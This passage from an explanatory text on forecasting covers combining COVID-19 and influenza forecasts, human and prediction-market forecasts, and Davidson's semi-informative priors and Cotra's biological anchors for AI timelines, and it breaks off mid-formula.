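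Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists before 2030. Tests with the research group SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, already matched them. By the experts' conditional forecasts, the yearly risk without further safeguards was therefore already 1.5%, five times the baseline of 0.3%. Checking the forecasts of the risk itself will take far longer. It would take about 250 years without such an epidemic to shift the odds by a factor of 20 in favor of 0.3% over 1.5%.

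## COVID-19 and influenza forecasts pooled and tested against outcomes

During an epidemic, forecasters find out every week how well they did, whereas nobody will live long enough to check an estimate of how often laboratories cause pandemics. In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths and combined them into a single forecast, or ensemble. By May 2022 the hub held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

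### Two kinds of model and a baseline

Some teams used compartmental models, like the susceptible–infected–recovered model fitted to the boarding-school outbreak. In the simplest version, the number of new infections in each time step is

β × S × I / N,

where β is the transmission rate, S and I are the numbers of susceptible and infected people, and N is the whole population. A fixed share of the infected recover in each step. Infections grow quickly while nearly everyone is susceptible, then slow down as S falls, so the model can predict a peak before the data show one. It is a mechanism argument in the form of a calculation.

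Other teams used statistical models, which are based on patterns in recent counts, sometimes along with data on travel or doctor visits, and do not represent the process of infection. Extending a recent trend in this way differs from using a base rate. *Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) describes the division between mechanistic and statistical models, although many teams mixed the two approaches.

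The hub's naive baseline comes closer to a true base rate. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. The central forecast is last week's count, and the spread around it comes from every past week-to-week change in the same place, with a rise and a fall of each size treated as equally likely. If a state had 100 deaths last week, and its past changes were 10, 20 and 40, the baseline spreads next week's forecast over 60, 80, 90, 110, 120 and 140. It repeats the step for later weeks, so the range widens. The reference class is the state's own earlier weeks, and a model that can't beat this baseline adds nothing useful.

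Teams submitted quantiles, the values that the outcome should fall below with stated probabilities. The hub graded them with the weighted interval score, which averages over many prediction intervals and is better when lower. Each interval's score is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. If a team gives a 50% chance of between 40 and 60 deaths, and there are 30, the width is 20 and the penalty is four times the miss of 10, for a total of 60. The hub divided each model's average score by the baseline's, adjusting for the difficulty of the forecasts that each team chose to make. A model with a relative score below 1 did better than the baseline.

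### How the models did

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. Eighteen of the 28 beat the baseline. The ensemble came first, with 39% less error than the baseline (a relative score of 0.61).

The two best single models scored 0.63 and 0.64, so the ensemble was only slightly better than its best member. However, nobody knew at the start which models would do best, and the worst model scored 3.17. The ensemble was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. It ranked in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts, although it made the best forecast less often than any other model. Its 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, while those of three other models did so less than half the time.

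Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast every state 20 weeks ahead, the error at that range was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. But the baseline lost accuracy faster than many of the models. Eleven models had a lower average error than the baseline one week ahead, compared with 19 at four weeks. Last week's count is a good guide to next week's, so a model has more chance to improve on the baseline further ahead, even though its forecasts are less accurate there.

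Cases were harder to forecast than deaths. Deaths usually rise after cases do, so a model of deaths can start from infections that have already happened. Models of cases had no equally reliable early signal. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* analysed 9.7 million case forecasts and found that only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, posted as the Omicron variant spread, reported cases fell outside the ensemble's 95% intervals in most places, even for forecasts one week ahead.

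European results were similar. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* fixed its evaluation rules before 13 teams made their forecasts, so nobody could choose a favourable test afterwards. Several models beat the baseline up to four weeks ahead for deaths, but only at shorter range for cases. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* continued the project until April 2021. Over both periods combined, the ensemble's case forecasts for three and four weeks ahead were no better than repeating the last count.

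### Where the mechanism helped and where it failed

The best models in Cramer and colleagues' comparison included both mechanistic and statistical ones, so neither kind was clearly superior. Extra data alone did not make a model good. The models shared a weakness at turning points, predicting too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling.

A mechanistic model can fail at a peak if it assumes that growth will continue. If cases have been growing by 30% a week, a model that keeps the growth rate constant predicts 2.9 times as many cases in four weeks. If people change their behaviour and growth stops after one week, cases will be only 1.3 times their starting level. The model's forecast is more than twice the true figure, and the baseline, which predicts no change, is much closer. In principle, a compartmental model can predict a peak caused by a shortage of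 susceptible people. But governments were changing restrictions quickly in late 2020, and only 7 of Cramer and colleagues' 28 models explicitly assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period.

The same assumption can help early in a wave. In July 2021 the Karlen-pypm model was the only one at the US hub to predict the rapid growth in cases from the Delta variant, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. Something similar happened to the JHUAPL-Bucky model when Omicron arrived. Even when a mechanism correctly describes how infections multiply, forecasters still need to predict separately when people or governments will intervene.

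Combining models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* found that England's combined projections fitted the data better than those of individual models during the Omicron waves. The combined projections were still least accurate around peaks and troughs. If every model projects that the current trend will continue, their average will too.

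### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

Each model forecasts a count as a probability distribution. The linear pool averages the probabilities that the models assign to each outcome, while quantile averaging averages their forecast values at each quantile.

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, use two bell curves to illustrate the difference between quantile averaging and the linear pool. Suppose one model's forecast of next week's hospital admissions has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and another's has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5. The first forecast gives a 97.5% chance of fewer than 119.6 admissions, and the second gives the same chance of fewer than 129.8. Quantile averaging takes the midpoint of these two values, 124.7, and does the same at every other probability.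 The result is a single bell curve with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5. The linear pool has two humps, near 100 and 120.

| | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 110 | 110 |
| Standard deviation | 12.7 | 7.5 |
| Chance of 105 to 115 admissions | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of more than 125 admissions | 8.2% | 2.3% |

The two methods always give the same mean, but the linear pool's variance also includes the disagreement between the models. The average of the two variances is 62.5, and the spread between the two means adds 100. For a hospital with room for 125 new patients, the estimated risk of running out of beds is more than three times as high under the linear pool.

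Howerton and colleagues argue that the choice between a linear pool and quantile averaging should depend on why the models disagree. If each model describes a different way the world might be, their disagreement reflects real uncertainty, which the linear pool keeps. If the models are all noisy estimates of the same distribution, their disagreement is closer to measurement error, and quantile averaging lets the errors cancel.

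They tested this by simulating outbreaks among 1,000 people. Four models differed on the transmission rate and, in some simulations, on whether immunity wears off. Total cases over a year are usually between 500 and 1,000 if immunity lasts, but a lasting epidemic can bring them to between 1,500 and 2,000 if it wears off. When the models differed on immunity, quantile averaging put the second hump of its forecast between 1,000 and 1,500, where hardly any of the models predicted the total would fall. The linear pool scored better for 84% of the simulated outcomes.

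Waning immunity made little difference to the size of the largest weekly peak, which came too early to be affected much. For peak size, quantile averaging did better on 54% of outcomes, and on 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates. The test favoured the models because nearly the same model generated the outcomes, but it clearly shows how each method can go wrong.

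*Forecast combinations* cites a 2017 study by Busetti, from outside epidemiology, in which quantile averaging beat both the linear and the logarithmic pool when individual forecasts had large biases. But quantile averaging doesn't fix overconfidence, because if every model's range is too narrow, the average range will be too.

Forecasts of dates can raise the same problem as the dispute about immunity. If one forecast puts a technology five years away and another puts it fifty years away, a quantile average may be centred on 27 years, a date that may be unlikely under both forecasts. The linear pool would keep both possibilities.

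### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The US hub first combined forecasts by averaging their quantiles with equal weights, then switched to the median in July 2020. Teams occasionally submitted wild forecasts because of software errors or faulty data. If five models predict 90, 100, 105, 110 and 2,000 deaths, the mean is 481 and the median is 105. Howerton and colleagues note that taking the median of probabilities usually gives the same result as taking the median of quantiles, so using the median also largely avoids the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles.

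Ray and colleagues compared this simple method with weights trained on past performance. Each week they took the ten models with the best records over the previous 12 weeks and gave each a weight proportional to

e^(−θ × relative score).

When θ is zero, all the weights are equal. If θ is 5 and there are only two models, with scores of 0.6 and 1.0, the better one gets 88% of the weight. The researchers chose the value of θ that would have worked best over the same 12 weeks.

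Trained weights did better than equal weights while the researchers were developing the method. They then froze the design and tested it on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. It still did better for US deaths, but it did worse for US cases, and in Europe it did worse than the equally weighted median for both. (Many European teams covered only a few countries, which left some places with very few of the top ten models.)

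For deaths, the same few models kept forecasting well, so past scores were a useful guide. For cases, the weights adjusted too late. Karlen-pypm earned a large weight by forecasting the Delta wave well, just before its forecasts became the worst at the hub. The best weights for each week, calculated in hindsight, were only weakly related to the best weights for the week before.

Limiting any one model to 20% or 30% of the weight greatly improved the case forecasts, mostly around peaks. The researchers found this limit partly by looking back at the same data, so the estimated gain may be somewhat too high. The hub adopted a 30% cap in January 2022, two months after it switched to trained weights for death forecasts.

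Equal weights therefore did well because the best weights kept changing, not because the models were equally good. Ray and colleagues point out that some models were very similar, so equal weights can count the same idea several times, a weakness that scores alone don't reveal.

### Adding human forecasts

People can use news that a model doesn't include, such as a lockdown announced that morning. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, collected forecasts from volunteers for 21 weeks from October 2020. Thirty-two people took part, but usually about six forecast any one target, and most dropped out after one attempt. The table gives scores for forecasts two weeks ahead, divided by the score of an ensemble of other teams' models, so a value below 1 means a better score than the ensemble's.

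| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the volunteers | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Model that assumes constant spread per infected person | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Model that derives deaths from earlier cases | not used | 1.22 |

The volunteers adapted fastest when German cases stopped rising in November, possibly because they knew about the new restrictions. They did worse on deaths, where it helps to calculate the delay between a positive test and a death. They were also badly overconfident. Their 90% intervals for cases contained the outcome only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead.

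Adding the volunteers' forecasts to the ensemble improved its case forecasts at every range but mostly made its death forecasts worse. Adding the model that derived deaths from cases would have improved the ensemble's death forecasts at every range, even though that model alone performed worse than the ensemble, perhaps because its errors differed from those of the other models.

In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with 90 participants over 13 weeks in 2021. This time the result depended on the scoring scale. On the original counts, the combined human forecast scored 1.05 for cases and 1.06 for deaths relative to the European hub's ensemble, where lower scores are better. On a logarithmic scale, which measures proportional errors, it scored 0.91 and 0.97. The ensemble tended to predict fewer cases than the humans did.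 This improved its score at the peak, when errors in raw counts are largest, but worsened it while cases were rising.

Participants could also forecast the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, and let a model calculate cases and deaths from it. This combines judgement and mechanism in one calculation instead of averaging separate forecasts. It did about as well as direct forecasting for cases but scored roughly 2 for deaths, on either scale. Before submitting, participants could see the cases their number implied but not the deaths, and they couldn't change the model's assumed ratio of deaths to cases. That ratio was probably changing at the time, so a reasonable estimate of the reproduction number could still produce a poor forecast of deaths.

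McAndrew and colleagues combined computer models with human forecasts from the websites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open. They collected more than 3,000 original and revised predictions in six monthly surveys from January to June 2021. According to Bosse and colleagues, the human ensemble roughly matched the models on cases but did worse on deaths. McAndrew and colleagues report that human judgement can improve a combined forecast. But they had only six forecasts each of national cases and deaths, all made while the US epidemic was shrinking, and they describe the work as generating hypotheses.

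In a smaller experiment, reported in *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025), Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues tested experts' experience when they had little time for analysis. They gave 114 public health officials and other experts five minutes for each of two questions about Pennsylvania's 2024–25 influenza season. For the share of cases from the H3 type of the virus, the experts as a group gave a probability of 0.25 to the range that turned out to be correct, compared with 0.06 from a simple model. For peak hospital admissions, the experts gave the correct range 0.05 and the model gave it 0.07.

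The peak was 4,318, more than three times the highest of the previous three seasons. Several experts said they had started from those seasons' peaks of 200, 1,299 and 933. They used a base rate much as forecasting courses recommend, but three seasons soon after a pandemic were a poor reference class. Two questions in one state are too few to show whether the experts or the model were better.

### Influenza seasons and prediction markets

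The CDC has run a similar influenza project, FluSight, since 2013. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) assessed forecasts of weekly hospital admissions. In the first season, 6 of 23 models beat the baseline and the ensemble came second. In the next, 12 of 18 beat the baseline and the ensemble came fifth, with a relative score of 0.77. An ensemble is therefore not always the best forecast, though only one model beat this one in both seasons.

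That model was statistical and scored 0.74 and 0.67. The best model of the second season, MOBS-GLEAM, was mechanistic. It scored 0.61, after doing slightly worse than the baseline the year before. Another mechanistic model came last in the second season with 1.88, but on a logarithmic scale it scored 0.82 and beat the baseline. Rapid change was again the main difficulty. In one week of November 2022, the ensemble's 95% intervals for the week ahead contained the outcome in only 29% of places.

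*Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) compared 16 markets on the betting site Polymarket with the FluSight models. The markets covered US influenza hospitalisations from January to May 2026. They ranked in roughly the bottom quarter, and the FluSight ensemble beat them on every score, even though traders could use any new information and lost money when they were wrong.

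Dudley and Magdaleno then looked for the linear pool of market and ensemble that would have scored best. Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, the best weight on the market was zero. They chose this weight after seeing the outcomes, which should have made any benefit from including the market easy to find. Under a third score, the best weight was 18%, but the improvement was under 1%.

For measles, a standard statistical method that used only past case counts beat the markets in every month from January to April 2026. Its average logarithmic score was about 34% better.

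Some traders were plainly not using public information. In the first influenza market, they put nearly 8% of the probability on totals below the number already reported, even though a running total cannot fall. The markets were also small, with $15,000 to $25,000 in bets in a typical week, compared with about $3.7 billion on the 2024 US presidential election. The comparison with FluSight may slightly understate the markets' accuracy, because it averaged prices over each market's whole life and may have included prices set before FluSight's forecasts. The result comes from only a few markets on a single site, so it is a reason to distrust small disease markets for now, but weak evidence about how well larger ones could perform.

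### Which lessons depend on fast feedback

Epidemic forecasting is a good case for learning how to combine forecasts, because dozens of teams predicted the same quantities in the same format and most forecasts could be checked against outcomes within four weeks.

Trained weights depend on a record of past forecasts and outcomes, and they help only if the models that did better in the past continue to do better. They failed for COVID-19 cases despite a large record, so there is little reason to trust precise weights for an event that has never happened. The median can be used without past outcomes, but it requires several forecasts. With only two, such as one base rate and one mechanism argument, it equals the mean and gives no protection if one of them is badly wrong.

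A forecaster can choose between the linear pool and quantile averaging without outcome data by asking what the disagreement between the forecasts is about. But quantile averaging makes sense only for quantities such as counts or dates, so it can't combine two probabilities of a yes/no event.

Even the hub's record contains less evidence than its size suggests. Cramer and colleagues compared models across about 17,000 combinations of week, place and forecast length, but outcomes in neighbouring states often rose and fell together, and the period included only about four major waves. The record therefore provides plenty of evidence about ordinary weeks but not much about turning points, when a good forecast would have been most useful.

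## Semi-informative priors as a base rate for AGI

Nobody has built an AGI, so a base rate can draw only on the years in which people tried and failed and on the record of other ambitious projects. Davidson (2021) combined the two in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. He then imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth founded the field of AI. Each year this person learns only how much research and computation went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson's central estimate was that in 2021 this person should assign a probability of about 8% to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

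### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of N days. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and assumed that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. These assumptions give a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2). You get the same number if you add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and take the fraction of days with a sunrise.

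For AGI, each year is a trial, and every trial so far has failed. After 64 failures, from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance in 2021 and a 20% chance by 2036.

Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but it would also have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Using months instead of years as trials raises the ten-year chance to 99% but leaves the 2036 forecast at about 20%. Davidson objects that this forecast inherits the early optimism. Under the rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived so far, but people already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects usually take decades.

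### The formula and its four inputs

Davidson kept the trials but made four inputs adjustable. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes, v, determines how slowly the estimated probability falls from f as failures accumulate. The other two inputs are the date from which failures count and the definition of a trial. Laplace's rule, as applied above, has f = 1/2, v = 1, a start in 1956 and trials of one year.

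The forecaster's beliefs about the unknown chance p follow a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(v−1) × (1 − p)^(w−1),

where w is the number of virtual failures. Its mean is v/(v + w), which is f. Every failed trial multiplies the density by (1 − p), so n failures simply add n to w. The new mean is v/(v + w + n). Since v + w equals v/f, this is the same as 1/(1/f + n/v). With one virtual success, the chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore

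1/(1/f + n).

Davidson's central value for f was 1/300. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/364, or 0.27%. For the 16 years to 2036, we multiply the chances of failing in each year:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379.

Nearly all the terms cancel, leaving a 95.8% chance of no AGI and so a 4.2% chance of AGI. In general, the chance of success within the next m trials is m/(1/f + n + m − 1).

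The gamma distributions for laboratory-caused pandemics worked in almost the same way, with their shape parameter corresponding to v. The AGI prior has the weight of 300 years of observation, so 64 years without AGI only lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364.

Under this formula, 64 failures keep the chance of AGI by 2036 to 20% or less, however high f was, so they are a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure that AGI is imminent. But they hardly change the forecast of someone who began with a low f. At f = 1/1000, the chance by 2036 is 1.5%, and it would have been 1.6% without any update. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI reaches 50% after 1/f − 1 trials, so this forecaster began by giving AGI only a 50% chance of arriving within about a thousand years.

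The number of virtual successes and the start date matter less. With f = 1/300, the forecast falls from 4.2% to 3.6% with half a virtual success and rises to 5.1% with ten. Starting in 2000 gives 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.22%, but this assumes that a year in the Bronze Age was as likely to produce AGI as a year now. When Davidson weighted each year by technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 amounted to 139 trials, and the forecast was 3.1%.

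### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Most of the forecast depends on f, which Davidson set using four reference classes. He considered the most informative class to be technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. To allow for failures, which the list omits, he cautiously assumed a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort, which corresponds to f = 1/300. A more optimistic reading gave 1/50.

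Two other classes set upper limits on f. Technologies that transformed work and society have been so rare that f should be below about 1/130. If f were much above 1/100, the same reasoning applied to everything scientists were trying to build in 2020 would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs per decade. The last class was notable mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 of these per year. This class had the best data, but Davidson thought it the least relevant.

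He combined the four informally and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a probability of AGI by 2036 between 1.5% and 8.9%. This is close to what Muehlhauser recommended. The weights are again a matter of judgement, because someone has to decide that AGI is more like a field's central ambition than like a theorem.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the report, calls the reference classes and the adjustments for other kinds of trial the most important parts of the framework. (It mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is roughly the resulting chance by 2036.)

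### Counting research and computation instead of years

A calendar year counts the same whether ten people or ten thousand are working on AI. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. He based this on a standard economic model of research,

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ,

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant and φ describes how much past progress helps or hinders new work. If φ is below 1, as economic data suggest, A is proportional to total researcher-years raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). Each 1% increase in research then raises the technology by a fixed percentage. He assumed that each such step has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

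If AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for US research, this version would give the same forecasts as calendar years. But the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, which gives roughly 2.5 times as many trials. The 64 past years then count as about 159 trials and the 16 future years as about 40. With f still at 1/300 for an ordinary year, the chance by 2036 is 40/(300 + 159 + 39), or 8%. Faster growth adds past failures as well as future trials, so 2.5 times as many trials don't quite double the forecast.

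In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. This requires an estimate of how much computation has the same effect as a given amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings, while total research effort roughly doubled. Davidson took one doubling of research to be worth about five doublings of computation. At that rate, a tenfold increase in computation counts as about 11 ordinary years of research. The chance of AGI by 2036 would then be 7% if the largest training run cost $100 million and 13% if it cost $100 billion, assuming computing prices fell another 100-fold by that year. He averaged these with higher estimates based on the computation in brains and in evolution, an approach that his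 colleague Ajeya Cotra was developing separately.

| What counts as a trial | Cautious inputs | Central inputs | Aggressive inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The central forecast nearly quadruples between the first row and the last. The increase comes entirely from a claim that computation drives progress in AI and a projection of how much computation people will buy, not from new cases in a reference class. A forecaster who starts from the last row and then raises the probability because computation is growing fast would be counting the same evidence twice.

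### The prior over rules

Each choice of inputs gives a different rule, so Davidson put a prior over the rules. He then used Bayesian model averaging to update it on the absence of AGI by 2020, which reduced the weight on rules that had assigned a high probability to AGI by then.

He uses a red button to illustrate why the weights have to change. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound and a 50% chance that it makes one on half of all presses. You should then give three silent presses at least a 50% chance. But if you keep the weights equal after every silent press, you give each press a 25% chance of a sound, so three silent presses get only a 42% chance.

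Suppose the rule that AGI is impossible has a starting weight of 20%, and the rule with f = 1/100 has the other 80%. Under the second rule, 64 years of failure had a probability of 99/163, or 61%, while under the "impossible" rule it had a probability of 100%. The weights become 0.20 and 0.8 × 0.61 = 0.49, which rescale to 29% and 71%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 71% of 8.9%, or 6.3%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of f. The last row applies it to Laplace's rule, and all the other rows match Davidson's published figures.

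| First-trial probability | Chance by 2036 under this rule alone | Weight on "impossible" after 2020 | Chance by 2036 with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 21% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 23% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 29% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 37% | 7.9% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 67% | 5.9% |
| 1/2 | 20% | 94% | 1.1% |

Laplace's rule is the most optimistic but ends up with the lowest forecast. It gave only a 1 in 65 chance to 64 failures in a row, so almost any alternative explains the record better, and the only alternative here is that AGI will never happen. If milder alternatives are included, the weight shifts to them instead. When f = 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 start with equal weights, they end with 7%, 36% and 56%, and the forecast falls from 9.5% to 5.4%. The update is small within Davidson's preferred range, where equal weights on 1/100 and 1/1000 become 39% and 61% and the forecast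 falls from 5.2% to 4.4%.

For his central estimate, he put 30% on each of the three kinds of trial and 10% on "impossible", which gave about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. A cautious set of inputs, with f = 1/1000 and no weight on computation, gave 1% and 5% for the same dates. An aggressive set, with f = 1/100 and most of the weight on a late start, gave 18% and 35%. He chose all the starting weights by intuition.

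### Objections and replies

A trial of AGI is hard to define because attempts to build it don't divide naturally into separate trials. Davidson answers that the size of a trial doesn't matter as long as f changes with it. For example, a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years requires f = 1/181 for yearly trials and 1/2161 for monthly ones, and both then give 6.2% by 2036. Adjusting f settles the choice between months and years but not the choice between years and computation, so there he makes a judgement and gives each kind of trial equal weight.

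The reference classes are open to the charge of arbitrariness familiar from reference class tennis. Reviewers of the report suggested others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would give a much lower f. Davidson calls his own arguments from the classes "fairly weak" and says that one could reasonably differ from his numbers by at least a factor of three. He replies that several weak constraints can still narrow the range, and that alchemy never had a large, growing scientific field behind it or a working example like the human brain. Another problem is that anyone who sets f in 2021 already knows that AGI didn't arrive in the 20th century, and may choose a low value for that reason. Updating on the 64 failures would then count them twice.

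The assumption of a constant chance seems plainly false. AGI was much less likely in 1957 than in 2020, because many of the things it might need didn't exist yet. Davidson tested this by supposing that AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty, while keeping the chance of AGI within the first century at 25%. The forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. It rises because AGI becomes less likely in the early years, so it has to become more likely in the later ones to keep the total at 25%.

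This reply works only because the model treats the number of missing achievements as uncertain. Knowing that number could change the forecast a lot. With Laplace's rule applied to each achievement, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one is missing, 4% if two are, and 0.8% if three are. Finding out how many are missing requires looking at what AI systems can do, which the framework excludes by design.

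Davidson accepts this limitation and offers the result as a starting point, to be adjusted for evidence about how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is improving. Raising the probability from 8% to 50% requires evidence that is about 11.5 times more likely if AGI is coming by 2036 than if it isn't. Several years of observed progress could conceivably provide it.

### The years since 2021

By December 2026, nobody had built a system that met Davidson's definition of AGI. If we count 2026 as the sixth failed year since his report, the yearly rule with f = 1/300 lowers the chance of AGI in the next year only from 1/364 to 1/370. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%, almost entirely because ten years remain instead of sixteen.

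These six years also provide almost no evidence for choosing between rules. The probability that they would pass without AGI was 96% with f = 1/100, 99% with f = 1/1000, and 92% even under Laplace's rule.

The projections of spending are easier to check. In September 2020 the most expensive known training run was for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, at about $4.6 million. In the conservative version of his computation forecast, Davidson assumed that the largest run by 2036 would cost $100 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. The conservative version therefore assumed too little spending, its main input, which is a reason to prefer the versions that assume more. The higher spending doesn't show that each increase in computation raises the chance of AGI by as much as the model assumes.

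Failure to reach AGI despite such growth lowers the framework's estimate surprisingly little. Suppose the largest training run now uses a thousand times as much computation as GPT-3's. At the exchange rate above, this counts as about 33 more ordinary years of failure, on top of about 193 before 2020. The estimated chance of success per ordinary year's worth of computation then falls by only about 6%.

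Davidson calculated that ruling out AGI by 2025 would lower his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. AGI did not arrive by then, so the report's method now makes AGI by 2036 look less likely than it did in 2021, even though AI systems can do far more. The method counts a year without AGI as the same failure whether progress was rapid or absent, as long as the inputs grew equally. This is a good reason not to use 4.6% as a final forecast, but it doesn't show that 8% was a bad starting point in 2021.

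A better test would apply the method to many technologies. Davidson suggested collecting the developments that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the 20th century, forecasting each one from what was known then, and checking whether the probabilities were calibrated.

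## Biological anchors as a weighted mixture of mechanism estimates

Davidson deliberately left out what an AI would need to match people, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra started from that question. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI), meaning one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when somebody could afford that much. Her median date was about 2050. She called the report a work in progress, but the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that it was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

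### From a brain to a training run

Cotra measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. She estimated the human brain's computation at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The AI designs of 2020 seemed somewhat less efficient than brains, so she allowed a transformative model ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of work at human speed.

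If such a model had the same ratio of computation to parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as existing networks, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Experiments on smaller networks suggested that the amount of training data needed grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. Extrapolating this trend gives about 10¹³ data points.

The last input is the effective horizon length, H, which is roughly how much work the model has to do before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, H may be about a second. For running a research project, it could be years. The total is then

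training FLOP = FLOP per second × H × number of data points.

If H is about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, this comes to 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 10¹³, or about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra used wide distributions instead of single numbers, and her median for horizons around this length was about ten times higher. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty, so she split it into three ranges and treated each as a separate hypothesis, or "anchor". Three more anchors came from other biological comparisons.

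| Anchor | What training a TAI would take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About what a brain computes from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with H up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with H in years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
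| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with H from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The medians come from a summary by Epoch AI, which accidentally swaps the weights on the short and long horizons.

Cotra set the weights by judgement. She treated the long-horizon estimate as a cautious default and gave an 80% chance that the compute it calls for, or less, would be enough. She gave a 90% chance for the evolution estimate or less. She could see how someone might say one third instead of 80%, which would have moved nearly half of the total weight to the cases that need the most compute.

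Cotra also took some account of the fact that nobody had built TAI yet. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP and $1 million to train. If that were enough for TAI, some company would probably have built it already. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of anything below 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. She allowed for this loss when she chose her weights, whereas Davidson had used Bayes' rule to lower the weight of rules that implied AGI would arrive too early.

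### From a training run to a date

To get dates, Cotra projected three trends from 2025 onwards. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that spending on the largest training run would double every two years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. She capped each trend. Spending, for example, could not exceed 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

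Together the three determine effective computation, which is the amount that somebody can buy multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Write R₁, R₂ and so on for the anchors' requirements, w₁, w₂ and so on for their weights, and E(y) for the effective computation that somebody could afford in year y. The probability that a TAI is affordable by then is

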